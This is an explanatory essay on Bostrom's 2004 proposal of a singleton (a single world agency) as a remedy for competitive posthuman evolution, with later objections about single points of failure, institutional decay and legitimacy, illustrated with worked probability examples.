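# Early objections to a single world agency as the remedy for posthuman evolution

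## What Bostrom proposed in 2004 and why

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, introduced this sense of the word. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) worried that posthumans, descendants or creations of humanity with capacities far beyond those of people today, might compete for resources, and that the competition might gradually eliminate consciousness, leisure, friendship and much else that makes life worth having. He argued that if evolution is heading that way by default, only a singleton can change its course.

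Over the next decade or so, critics attacked the idea itself or world government in general, on grounds that also apply to the idea. They asked who could have the right to set up such an agency, and whether anyone could build one without a war. They feared a permanent tyranny, or a civilisation that stopped learning. Some doubted that central control would do better than the competition it replaced. Bostrom shared some of these fears. His argument has several conditional steps, and the objections apply to different ones.

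### Two bad futures

Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, which holds that because evolution has carried life from single cells to minds, languages and science, people may trust it to continue in desirable directions. He gave two reasons for doubt. The first is that a record of past success is poor evidence of how reliable the process is, because the failures leave no observers. If life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before anyone there could wonder about its origins, every observer would still look back on an unbroken record of success. The second reason, on which the rest of the paper depends, is that even a dependable past trend need not continue. Complexity and intelligence could keep increasing while everything people value disappears.

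He described two ways this could happen. In one, which he called the Mindless Outsourcers, people learn to make emulations, copies of human brains that run on computers and can themselves be copied (Bostrom called them uploads). Engineers then learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind, such as a module for arithmetic or language, and connect them with modules from other minds. Modules that fit a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An emulation may still enjoy doing its own arithmetic, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but a competitor that rents arithmetic from a specialist gets more done. Competitive emulations outsource language too, and eventually even the decisions about their own lives.

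This scenario may end in an economy of interacting parts, some of them far more intelligent than anything alive today, in which nobody is conscious, even though no one ever decides to abolish the mind. Bostrom called this, in a sense, an uninhabited society. He objected that its wealth would benefit nobody. He did not object to silicon replacing neurons, and he would have counted a conscious machine as an inhabitant.

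The scenario requires that minds can be split into separate modules, and Bostrom conceded that this may not be possible. A mathematics module may have to fit its language module so closely that a bundle of modules roughly the size of a human mind remains the most efficient unit. But he saw no good reason to be confident of this. Human-type minds may be the best design for biological neurons, but no longer the best once engineers can copy parts at will and connect brains with high-bandwidth links.

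In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, beings remain conscious but lose most of their pleasures. People enjoy jokes, games, art, sex, dancing and parenthood because a taste for them helped their ancestors to leave descendants. Nothing guarantees that such tastes will remain an advantage. Future conditions may instead favor constant drudgery, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", and workers who spend time on pleasures like dancing would then be outcompeted by those who don't.

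Bostrom thought play might survive as display, but he did not think we should rely on it. Peacocks grow tails and people throw expensive parties partly because these things are hard to fake and so reveal health or wealth. But much of the display in nature serves sexual selection, and emulations would reproduce by copying. A future mind could also prove its qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect it, much as a lender today checks bank statements instead of judging customers by how they dress. Some display is also not worth having, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for rank by destroying wealth in public.

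### Why selection would speed up

Present life looks nothing like this, which Bostrom explained by saying that humans are out of evolutionary equilibrium. If men wanted above all to leave offspring, they would donate as much sperm as sperm banks would take. Most don't, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and for raising children, not for reproductive success itself, and birth control now lets them satisfy those desires while having few children. If technology and society stood still for long enough, selection would bring people's desires into line with reproductive success. Bostrom pointed to the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control and whose women, by the figures he cited, had nine children on average. For now, human generations are too long for this to matter much. The world economy has grown faster than the population, and average incomes have risen.

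Emulations would remove this brake. The economist Robin Hanson had explained how a decade earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), published in a transhumanist magazine (transhumanists hope to use technology to go beyond present human limits). An emulation needs no childhood or schooling, because the copy of a contract lawyer is already a contract lawyer. Suppose that a few such lawyers are willing to make copies whenever the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. They keep copying until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any of them will accept, and by then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of the person who will accept that wage. Investors would speed this up, because they want their loans repaid and so would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values to lend to. Hanson expected that, over many rounds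 of copying, values would shift towards whatever gave a line of copies the highest long-run return, and spending on "frills" that did not raise productivity would disappear.

Bostrom adopted most of this mechanism. He added that a population of emulations might double in days or less, and that a welfare programme that guaranteed each of them a minimum income while letting them copy freely would soon go bankrupt. Colonising space would not help for long, because even if a civilisation spread in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while a freely copying population would grow exponentially.

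Hanson was much more optimistic about the outcome. He expected that total wealth would rise, that most emulations would come to value life even when it was hard, and that ordinary people who owned a share of the new economy could stop working and get richer. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax emulations and compensate the losers rather than forbid copying. He noted that without a world government or strong agreements between states, a ban would only cause a delay, since some country would go ahead. The two men largely agreed about the mechanism but disagreed about how bad its results would be, and their disagreement became public in 2008.

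### The arithmetic of a small disadvantage

Bostrom used the name "eudaemonic agents" for those who keep the kind of life people value, with such things as enjoyment, friendship and art. Their rivals, the fitness-maximisers, use all their resources to survive and make more agents like themselves. Bostrom gave no figures, but a hypothetical example illustrates the effect of a small difference in growth rates. If the two populations start out equal, and the fitness-maximisers grow at 5% a year while the eudaemonic agents, who use a little of their resources for enjoyment, grow at 4.5%, both with continuous compounding, then the ratio of eudaemonic agents to fitness-maximisers after t years is e^(−0.005t). The eudaemonic agents' share of the total falls to 38% after a century, a little under 8% after 500 years, and about 0.7% after 1,000 years.

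Nobody in this example starves or loses property. The eudaemonic population grows throughout the thousand years, by a factor of more than 10^19. The absolute numbers are unrealistic, since no supply of matter could keep up with that growth. Bostrom distinguished two meanings of "outcompeted". A type of agent may lose its resources to others and go extinct, or it may keep what it has while its share of the total shrinks. He doubted that eudaemonic agents could hold on to their property indefinitely against neighbours who kept getting stronger. But he considered the shrinking share a disaster in itself, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

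Bostrom also relied on Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which presents a mathematical model of colonisation spreading between the stars. Hanson assumed that colonists differ in what they want, or can come to differ, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever lands first keeps it. If the process runs for long enough, the colonists at the frontier are those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. Colonies that linger to build something lasting fall behind. At the frontier, growth at each stop only just makes up for losses in flight, and on average one of the "seeds" that a colony launches survives to found another. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire. It mattered to Bostrom because enforcing existing property rights would not stop it, since nobody yet owns the resources at stake.

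A tax can stop the decline in the worked example. If some authority takes a tenth of the fitness-maximisers' growth, they too grow at 4.5%, and the two populations stay level for as long as the tax lasts. If the authority gives the proceeds to the eudaemonic agents, and these agents turn the proceeds into growth equally well, a twentieth is enough, and both populations grow at 4.75%. Such a tax is mild by ordinary standards, but Bostrom's proposal is drastic because of who has to pay it.

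### Why the agency could have no rivals

Bostrom first considered preventing fitness-maximisers from arising, which would make taxing them unnecessary. Emulations could make accidental mutations extremely rare by using error-correcting codes and checking each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change by growing, learning, enhancing themselves and joining with others, and no one can foresee all the results. To rule out unforeseen results, a society would have to forbid all experiment and reorganisation, and he considered such a static world undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also willingly copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to get ahead. Prevention would require these people to disappear, and he saw no practical and ethical way to achieve that.

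The remaining option was to change the incentives. A society could ban outsourcing outright, but the ban would be expensive if outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic kinds of mind, so that people would still outsource the tasks where the gain was largest.

Bostrom thought an authority might be needed to preserve eudaemonic agents. An economist might object that nobody today taxes investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves, and that agents who value a eudaemonic life could pay for it themselves. Bostrom gave three reasons why this might fail. First, powerful fitness-maximisers could take the others' property, by a coup or more quietly by influencing legislation. Second, values could drift. If eudaemonic agents or their offspring occasionally became fitness-maximisers, and fewer changed the other way, eudaemonic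 agents would gradually disappear. Third, their survival is a public good. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each can see that one contribution will make no noticeable difference, so each spends the money on something else.

Suppose an authority imposes the levy of a tenth on almost everyone. The taxed population grows at 4.5%, while an exempt group that starts at one millionth of its size grows at 5%. The exempt group catches up when e^(0.005t) reaches a million, which takes about 2,760 years, and a thousand years later it outnumbers the taxed population by 148 to 1. Starting the exempt group at one billionth instead adds only about 1,380 years. The growth gap matters far more, because the delay is inversely proportional to it. With a gap of 50 percentage points a year, which is plausible for minds that might double their numbers in days,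 the group that began at one millionth catches up in under 28 years.

Bostrom wanted an agency with global reach because a single country could not sustain such a policy alone. It could tax its fitness-maximisers and keep its own population eudaemonic, but its economy would grow more slowly, and rivals that cared only about output would overtake it. Selection would then act among states instead of among individuals. A country that saw this coming might cut its subsidies early to stay competitive, and the good things they supported would be lost before any rival had taken anything.

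The spread of farming is one historical example of this, which Assadi uses in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a later treatment of the same problem. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, and farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and no one had chosen that result for the species. The example is better evidence for the mechanism than for the outcome Bostrom feared, because farmers remained conscious and kept music and festivals.

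Assadi also argues that a world government is not the only thing that could restrain competition. Strong coordination among many independent actors could do so, as could a strong military advantage for defence. Coordination overlaps with Bostrom's proposal, because he was willing to call a stable alliance a singleton. Defence is a more serious alternative, since a community that nobody can conquer may ignore what its competitors do. In the example above, however, such defences would keep the eudaemonic agents alive but would not stop their share from falling to 0.7%, nor would they protect stars that nobody has reached. How much defence helps therefore depends on whether one agrees with Bostrom that a shrinking share is itself a disaster.

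Bostrom considered one way eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton at the start. If a general war for resources broke out, each side would probably include both eudaemonic agents and others, and coalitions would bargain for allies. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it by letting others scan their motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the eventual winners and have their protection for good. But a victorious alliance with no enemies left and a constitution its members cannot abandon would in effect be a singleton, reached through a destructive and dangerous war.

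### What a singleton could be

The idea was several years old by then. In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, Bostrom (1998) said he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He was already clear that it need not have a single mind, and that it was incompatible with Hanson's race for the stars because the race would be wasteful on a global scale. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) outlines the selection argument in eleven steps, including the tax on agents without hobbies and the warning that the tax does no good if only some societies impose it. He classed the outcome there as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and put it among the slow "whimpers" rather than the sudden "bangs" such as nuclear war.

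Bostrom gave the fullest definition of a singleton shortly after the 2004 paper, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would therefore not qualify if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were close enough to challenge it. Many singletons could exist in one universe, provided they were too far apart to affect each other.

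The definition does not specify the agency's form. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom even allowed for a singleton with no government at all, such as a moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough agents follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders do worse by staying out, so they join for selfish reasons and the code becomes universal. It counts as a singleton if it prescribes enough to make the whole world act in a coordinated way. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, and uncontrolled evolution was only one of the problems Bostrom listed, along with arms races and the scramble for space. The breadth of the concept makes it hard to argue against as a whole, since an objection that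 is fatal to a world dictatorship may not apply to a shared moral code.

Bostrom wanted the agency to make the resources held by eudaemonic agents as large as possible, or at least to keep them from falling to zero. This did not require eliminating every fitness-maximiser, since many would be harmless and some useful. Robots that own property but feel nothing might reduce the eudaemonic agents' share of total resources and still leave them with more in absolute terms, if the robots added enough to the total. To protect eudaemonic agents' resources, a singleton could use separate tax codes and subsidies, limit what non-eudaemonic entities may own, enforce property rights, and ban the creation of the most dangerous types. It could otherwise be minimal, perhaps a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and is almost undetectable in daily life.

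The condition of internal control is harder to reconcile with this limited intervention. A singleton must prevent any challenge to its constitution from ever arising within its own population, across cosmic distances and millions of years. Bostrom regarded this as essentially a technical problem. The singleton could give every colonist it sent out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to any offspring, and it could delay large-scale space colonisation until it had the technology to do this reliably.

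Bostrom said there was no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution would take the bad course. He treated what to do now as a separate question, because a singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, such as the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

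## The danger of a single point of failure, 2002 to 2006

Bostrom raised the first objection two years before he published the proposal in full. *Existential Risks* sorts the ways humanity could lose its future into four classes, called bangs, whimpers, crunches and shrieks. In a crunch, people live on but never become posthuman, while in a shriek, posthumans arise but realise only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. World government appears under both crunches and shrieks.

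In the crunch, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world. With surveillance or mind-control technology good enough to prevent any uprising, it might hold technology back permanently, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*. In the shriek, an intolerant world government acts on mistaken religious or ethical convictions and allows only a small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A small group might set up such a government by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. Bostrom listed another shriek in which a single emulation makes itself superintelligent and stops anyone else from following, which would also be a singleton by his later definition. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs, but he gave the shrieks substantial probability. Yet in the appendix to the same paper, he recommended a singleton as perhaps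 the only way to avoid the evolutionary whimper.

Such a regime is an existential disaster because nobody can end it. Bostrom counted even a global Nazi-style Reich as endurable, in his technical sense, if it lasted only a decade, because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom's 2005 note on singletons, published in a journal the following year, explains why recovery would be harder under a single agency. States go bad too, he wrote, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A state with a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors. Other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, inventions arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to a country where things go better. The inhabitants of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. The Cato Institute raises the emigration point against world government in general, arguing that people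 harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet".

The note also lists advantages of a singleton. If a single state or group gained a decisive technological lead, it could take enormous resources for itself and might become a singleton anyway. A singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Anyone who agrees with him has less reason to oppose all singletons and more reason to care which kind forms.

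### One agency or ten

Replacing several equally risky, independent agencies with a single one does not change the expected loss, but it makes losing everything more likely. If one agency governs everyone and has a 10% chance of going permanently bad, the expected loss is a tenth of civilisation. The expected loss is the same if ten independent agencies each govern a tenth of civilisation and each have that 10% chance. But the probability of losing everything is one in ten with the single agency and one in ten billion (0.1^10) with the ten.

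The ten are also much less likely to avoid any harm, because the probability that all of them stay good is 0.9^10, or about 35%, compared with 90% for the single agency.

| Share of civilisation that survives | One agency | Ten independent agencies |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 90% | 35% |
| At least nine tenths | 90% | 74% |
| At least eight tenths | 90% | 93% |
| At least one tenth | 90% | 99.99999999% |

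Someone who values a civilisation strictly in proportion to its size has no reason to prefer either arrangement, and each inhabitant faces a 10% risk under both. The spread of the risk matters morally if the last surviving parts have more value than their size suggests, for instance because they preserve knowledge that would otherwise vanish or can resettle the rest. Bostrom's 2002 rule of thumb, Maxipok, was to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", any outcome without an existential disaster. By that rule, the answer depends on how much loss is still okay. Ten agencies are slightly safer than one if a civilisation can lose two tenths of itself and still have most of its potential, but the single agency is safer if it can lose only one tenth.

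Resettlement matters more over longer periods. Suppose the 10% risk recurs every century. After 5,000 years, a single agency has a 0.5% chance of still being good. With ten agencies that never retake lost territory, the chance that at least one is still good is about 5%. But if the survivors retake all the lost territory before each new century begins, the chance of losing everything within 5,000 years is only about one in 200 million. Nearly all of the long-run safety in this example comes from survivors replacing the agencies that failed.

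That is also competition, and it favours whoever expands fastest. Bostrom wanted a singleton to stop this kind of selection, which is a greater danger with ten agencies than with one. If each agency has a 10% chance of letting fitness-maximisers loose, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. One may be enough, since its population can then outgrow all the others. Some weapons pose the same problem. *Existential Risks* warns that a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the natural environment could be terminal. In the example, total loss is more likely with ten agencies than with one if more than about one failure in ten also destroys the other nine agencies.

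The figure of one in ten billion also holds only if the agencies fail independently. Let c be the chance that a shared cause brings down all ten agencies at once, and q the chance that any given agency fails when there is no shared cause. Each agency's total risk is then c + (1 − c)q, and the chance of losing all ten is c + (1 − c)q^10. If c is 1% and each agency's total risk is still 10%, q is about 9.1% and the chance of losing all ten is almost exactly 1%. That is a hundred million times the earlier figure, although only a tenth of each agency's risk comes from the shared cause. Adding more agencies cannot bring that chance below c.

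A pandemic or an ideology that crosses borders could be such a cause. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a later essay about global governance in general, Hanson observed that national policies on pandemics, finance, nuclear power and much else already converge, because policy-makers belong to an integrated global community and are reluctant to stray far from its consensus. Nearly 200 sovereign states may therefore act much less independently than one would expect from their number.

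Bostrom replied in the 2005 note that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself. This would limit the damage from local mistakes, and people could still move to or learn from a neighbouring region. But the central agency is itself a shared cause of failure, so the chance that it goes bad is part of c, and a bad agency could abolish the variety. The regions cannot have the power to resist the agency, because it would then no longer be a singleton. Singletons too far apart to affect each other could be independent without competing, but they might share the same faults if they all descended from one founder with one constitution.

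### How an agency could fail from within

Simple error is one of several ways the agency itself could go bad. A government whose policies hold back its economy can usually see a neighbour doing better, but a world agency has no neighbour. It can still let regions try different policies and compare the results, so Bostrom's internal variety would help most with errors of this kind. It would help less with mistakes that only the centre can make, such as a flawed constitution.

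Corruption is harder to test for, because the people who would run the test may benefit from the corruption. Hanson argued that as the threat of outside competition weakens, politicians become freer to suppress dissent, entrench themselves, and concentrate on internal conflicts and rent seeking (gaining income through political favour without producing anything). A kingdom whose courtiers steal the army's pay may lose its next war, but a world agency would have no rival to defeat it.

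Hanson suspected a more general decay, which he called rot. Large software systems become harder to change as each alteration makes their parts more dependent on one another, until someone rewrites them from scratch. He saw similar patterns in legal codes, ageing firms and empires, but not in biospheres or industries with many competing firms, which keep renewing themselves. In 2023 he added a reference to a study by Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states decayed with age. He left open whether world governance would decay like a firm or renew itself like a biosphere, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. The historical evidence may not apply well to a world agency, since ageing empires had neighbours who could destroy them. An agency without rivals could last much longer in a decayed state.

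Bostrom's argument about selection also applies inside the agency. Suppose that a tenth of junior officials care more about holding office than about the agency's purpose, and that this makes them 10% more likely to win each promotion. After ten promotions, they make up 22% of those who remain, even if nobody takes a bribe or changes their mind. Similarly, departments compete for budgets, and those best at obtaining money grow regardless of how they spend it.

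Bostrom warned against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity or a tendency to expand its own powers. A superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules would have no officials seeking promotion, but it would still have to keep its goals through every repair and upgrade. Its builders could try to make those goals permanent, but any mistakes in them would then be permanent too. Suppose the builders have a 10% chance of choosing the wrong goals. If the goals are permanent, that risk stays at 10%. If later generations can revise the goals, they may correct the original mistake, but each century might also carry a 1% chance of an irreversible change for the worse. Under these assumptions, revision is safer for a little over 1,000 years and more dangerous after that. Over the millions of years Bostrom had in mind, even a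 tiny recurring risk of drift outweighs a moderate risk of error at the start, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the goals the founders choose.

A wrong choice could be disastrous even without corruption or decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considered a world run by futarchy, his proposed system in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. He thought a familiar kind of world government would probably be too incompetent to last long. But a futarchy told to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, and might meanwhile let the population shrink comfortably towards extinction.

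Space adds the problem of delay. The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so an order and the reply to it take at least eight and a half years. If a colony 40 light years away abandons its constitution, the news takes 40 years to reach Earth, and any force sent in response needs at least 40 more. By then a colony that grows at 5% a year is about 50 times larger. Nearby colonies could act sooner, provided they have stayed loyal.

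To keep colonies from breaking away, Bostrom proposed in 2004 giving colonists a lasting desire to obey before they left, but this would have to work almost every time. If a million colonies each have a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away, the chance that at least one does is 63%. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson called it "crazy hard" to constrain colonists so heavily and permanently that they could never contest control of Earth. He thought a stable Earth government would more likely stop them from leaving.

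### Hanson on collective suicide

Hanson also argued that a world government could destroy civilisation by its own decision. *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* begins with a person whose mood changes every month and who would die if it ever turned suicidal. To live 83 years, this person needs about 1,000 safe months in a row. Hanson applied the same reasoning to governments. He counted a mood as suicidal if it led to a wish to die, a fatal misjudgement or a refusal to listen to reason. If a universal government's mood changed once a second, it would need about 10^20 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years.

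Hanson argued that in a sufficiently decentralised world, when one power destroys itself, others tend to take over its place and resources. The same kind of resettlement made ten agencies so much safer than one in the earlier example, and it fails in the same circumstances. Hanson acknowledged that having many powers is no protection if each is large enough for its self-destruction to bring down civilisation. A reader replied to the post with the opposite conclusion, that because the United States and Russia already have weapons capable of this, perhaps a world government should reduce the number of actors who can use them.

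In 2002, Bostrom rated the probability of a mistaken collective suicide as extremely slight. But he was thinking of people who become convinced that humanity should stop existing, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes they will. Hanson's category is much wider, because it includes blunders by leaders who want to survive.

The same reader objected that political moods drift, with various forces pulling them back, rather than jumping at random from one extreme to another. In the United States, a new mood has to last about four years to win a majority in Congress. The reader also noted that most of the mass suicides Hanson had linked to followed a lost battle, when people preferred death to capture. A world government would have no foreign conqueror to fear, although it could still lose a civil war.

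Hanson's own analogy suggests another reply. He explained that people survive their moods partly because the mind is divided, and a majority of its parts rarely wants to die. A constitution can also divide power. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) reports a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney to require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use weapons of mass destruction. Deudney offers this as an alternative to a centralised world state.

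If five independent authorities must all agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a disastrous act, the chance that they approve it is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing something urgent, such as a response to an attack, they block it 41% of the time. If any three of the five can decide, the chance of either error is just under 1%. These figures assume that the authorities err independently, but a panic could easily affect all five. Deudney expects his arrangement to be stable at least as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor, which space colonies might change.

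A government that runs even a small risk of destroying itself each year will almost certainly do so eventually if the risk never falls. If the risk is one in 10,000 a year, the government has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 100,000. But if the risk starts at 10% a century and halves every century, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Hanson gave little reason to expect such a fall, and thought that moods would change over ever shorter periods.

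Jebari and Adler argue that world governance would reduce the risk of extinction by making wars and arms races between great powers less likely and by helping countries cooperate. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century, which would amount to 84% over 1,000 years if it stayed constant. They include looser unions of states as well as a single world state, so not everything they defend would be a singleton. They count only extinction, so a tyranny that kept everyone alive would not appear in their estimate. *Singleton*, an online essay on the benefits and risks of one-world government, also expects such a government to reduce most of the large risks, but not the risk of a stable tyranny with mass surveillance. It concludes that the case for more global coordination depends on how likely such a tyranny is.

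## Who could authorise a world agency: the question of legitimacy, 2004 to 2009

A world agency that never went bad could still lack legitimacy, meaning the right to rule rather than the power to do so. Bostrom explained in 2004 what the agency would have to do, but not who would be entitled to set it up. Legitimacy also raises separate questions about what idea of a good life the agency acts on and whether the people it governs can later change that idea or get rid of the agency. For example, an elected convention could found an agency that enforces the founders' tastes forever, while a conqueror could found one that later holds free elections.

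Every government faces these problems, but they would be harder for Bostrom's agency. It would tax some kinds of mind, subsidise others and ban the creation of the most dangerous, so it would help to decide who exists to judge it. A tax on alcohol, by contrast, does not reduce the number of drinkers who can vote against it. Suppose that 60% of the population oppose the agency's policy, that nobody changes their mind, and that descendants share their parents' views. If the policy lets the number of supporters grow at 5% a year but holds the growth of opponents to 4.5%, both compounded continuously, supporters become a majority after a little over 81 years.

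Nobody could consult most of the people affected before the agency was founded, because they would not have been born. If the agency lasted a million years, the population stayed at eight billion and each person lived for a century, 80 trillion people would live under it, and the founding generation would be one in 10,000 of them. Later generations could still give or refuse consent. But space colonists with the built-in obedience that Bostrom proposed would accept bad laws as willingly as good ones.

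Bostrom described one kind of supervision that rests on real consent, which he called a safety pact. People about to alter their own minds could empower agents they trust to undo the change if it turned them into someone they would not have approved of beforehand. An emulation could appoint a copy of itself to oversee it. But people can make such a pact only for themselves, so it cannot authorise an agency that governs everyone.

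### Rawls and Nagel on a world state

Political philosophers of the time were debating world government because of war, poverty and human rights, and the ones discussed here were not answering Bostrom. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls rejected world government, by which he meant a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. Following Kant, who feared a lifeless despotism, Rawls thought it would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil wars as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) lists many other liberal philosophers who rejected a world state.

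Rawls argued that a world government would be either a despotism or a fragile empire. A singleton could not be a fragile empire, because by definition it can prevent any internal threat. It could still be a despotism, but that objection is weaker against a machine that enforces a few background rules than against a central government. Even a minimal singleton, however, must control taxation and the allocation of territory.

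Rawls still wanted limits on states' independence. He would have let international organisations condemn unjust domestic institutions and, in grave cases, impose sanctions or even intervene by force. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed dividing ultimate authority, so that states would have final authority over some matters and a world government, with its own means of enforcement, over others. This could solve Bostrom's problem only if the world government had final authority over which minds may multiply and could win any dispute about who decides, which would make it close to a singleton.

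How the agency comes about may matter as much as its powers. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), a study of Kant, links the danger of despotism to a "state of states" established by coercion. On this reading, Kant saw a state as a group of individuals who organise themselves politically, with no rights independent of theirs. An agency that everyone joined freely might therefore escape the objection. But a singleton cannot tolerate independent powers strong enough to threaten it, so some would probably join under pressure.

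Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, offered a possible excuse for a world agency that begins without legitimacy. He argued that the egalitarian standards people apply within a state do not apply between states, because individuals have not directly authorised global institutions, and these institutions do not exercise sovereign power in their name. *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, a reply to Nagel, summarises his thesis as the claim that there is no justice outside the state. Nagel also observed that power has historically come before legitimacy. Global justice may therefore come about through global institutions that are effective but at first illegitimate, and people could later demand that these become accountable and fair.

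Subjects of past rulers, however, had some leverage, because kings needed taxes and soldiers and feared revolts and foreign rivals. A singleton would have nothing to fear from either, so it might never need to offer its subjects anything for their cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more optimistic theory that faces the same difficulty. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition will inevitably lead to a world state that recognises them all. He reasoned partly that smaller powers are gaining the capacity for violence, which makes their demands harder for great powers to ignore. If a singleton formed first and took that capacity away, it would also remove the pressure that was supposed to make the world state just.

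Nagel based the case for equality partly on the idea that citizens are responsible for the rules that coerce them. A student and a teacher in Pomona College's course *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) wondered whether that case is weaker under an authoritarian government, whose subjects have less responsibility for the rules. If so, a world dictatorship would owe its subjects less equality than a world republic would.

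### A test for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane, writing a year after Nagel, set out a test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). In their view, an institution has the right to rule only if two conditions hold. Its officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. The people subject to the rules must also have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that do not depend on whether they think a particular rule is good. An institution can meet this test without being fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress towards it.

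Buchanan and Keohane did not think the consent of states was enough, since many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak democracy may have little practical choice about joining the World Trade Organization, so its consent is hardly voluntary. Democracies also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. Global democracy, the obvious alternative, would need a worldwide public used to discussing common problems, a free press, and institutions to check officials. Buchanan and Keohane saw no reason to expect these in the foreseeable future.

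They proposed the Complex Standard, under which a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, although a few such states may refuse. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits without an excessively burdensome transition, or if its conduct departs badly from its stated procedures and goals.

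Outsiders may find these things hard to check, so the institution must also publish information in a usable form and justify its main policies in public. Independent critics must be able to challenge its goals and how it is held accountable. If it persistently withholds the information they need, they may presume it is illegitimate, just as a buyer may suspect the worst when a used-car seller refuses to let a mechanic inspect the car.

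Buchanan and Keohane meant this standard for institutions that do not seek a monopoly of force and that need the consent of states for their major actions. Keohane later adapted it to territories that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. Buchanan and Keohane did not discuss singletons, but this report applies their criteria to them in the table and the paragraphs after it. The standard is probably too lenient for a singleton, since an agency that nobody can resist should have to meet a stricter test than a trade body.

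| Form of singleton | Continuing consent | Independent criticism | Changing its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic | Through elections, but no region could become independent | Possible while courts and the press remain free | By vote, except where the constitution forbids it |
| Alliance of leading powers | From members, but not from everyone else | Possible if members allow it | By agreement among the members |
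| World dictatorship | None | Only if the ruler tolerates it | By the ruler's decision |
| Superintelligent machine | None after it starts, unless its builders provide for it | Difficult if nobody can follow its reasoning | Only as its original goals allow |
| Shared moral code | Partly voluntary, since those who refuse do worse | Possible, but critics may lose favourable treatment | No one has the authority to do it |

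The world republic comes closest to meeting Buchanan and Keohane's standard, but its voters could not be free to abolish the protection of eudaemonic agents, because selection might then resume after a single election. Bostrom allowed that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide its goals, but he also required it to prevent any challenge to its constitution. How well the republic meets the standard therefore depends on how much of its policy the founders write into that constitution.

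The criteria for rights, benefits and integrity depend more on how an agency behaves than on its form, since a machine could respect human rights and a republic could violate them. But the benefits of any singleton would be hard to judge, because people could not tell whether it had prevented a danger or the danger had never been real. If fitness-maximisers would need 1,000 years to displace everyone else, an agency that held them back would tax people for centuries to prevent something none of them had seen.

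Buchanan and Keohane allowed that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution that fails one or two of the criteria might still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, the world would be grim enough without it, and it has the resources and the will to correct the fault. A defender of the singleton could argue that runaway selection is such a case. But an agency designed to resist changes to its constitution would still find it hard to meet the condition about correcting faults.

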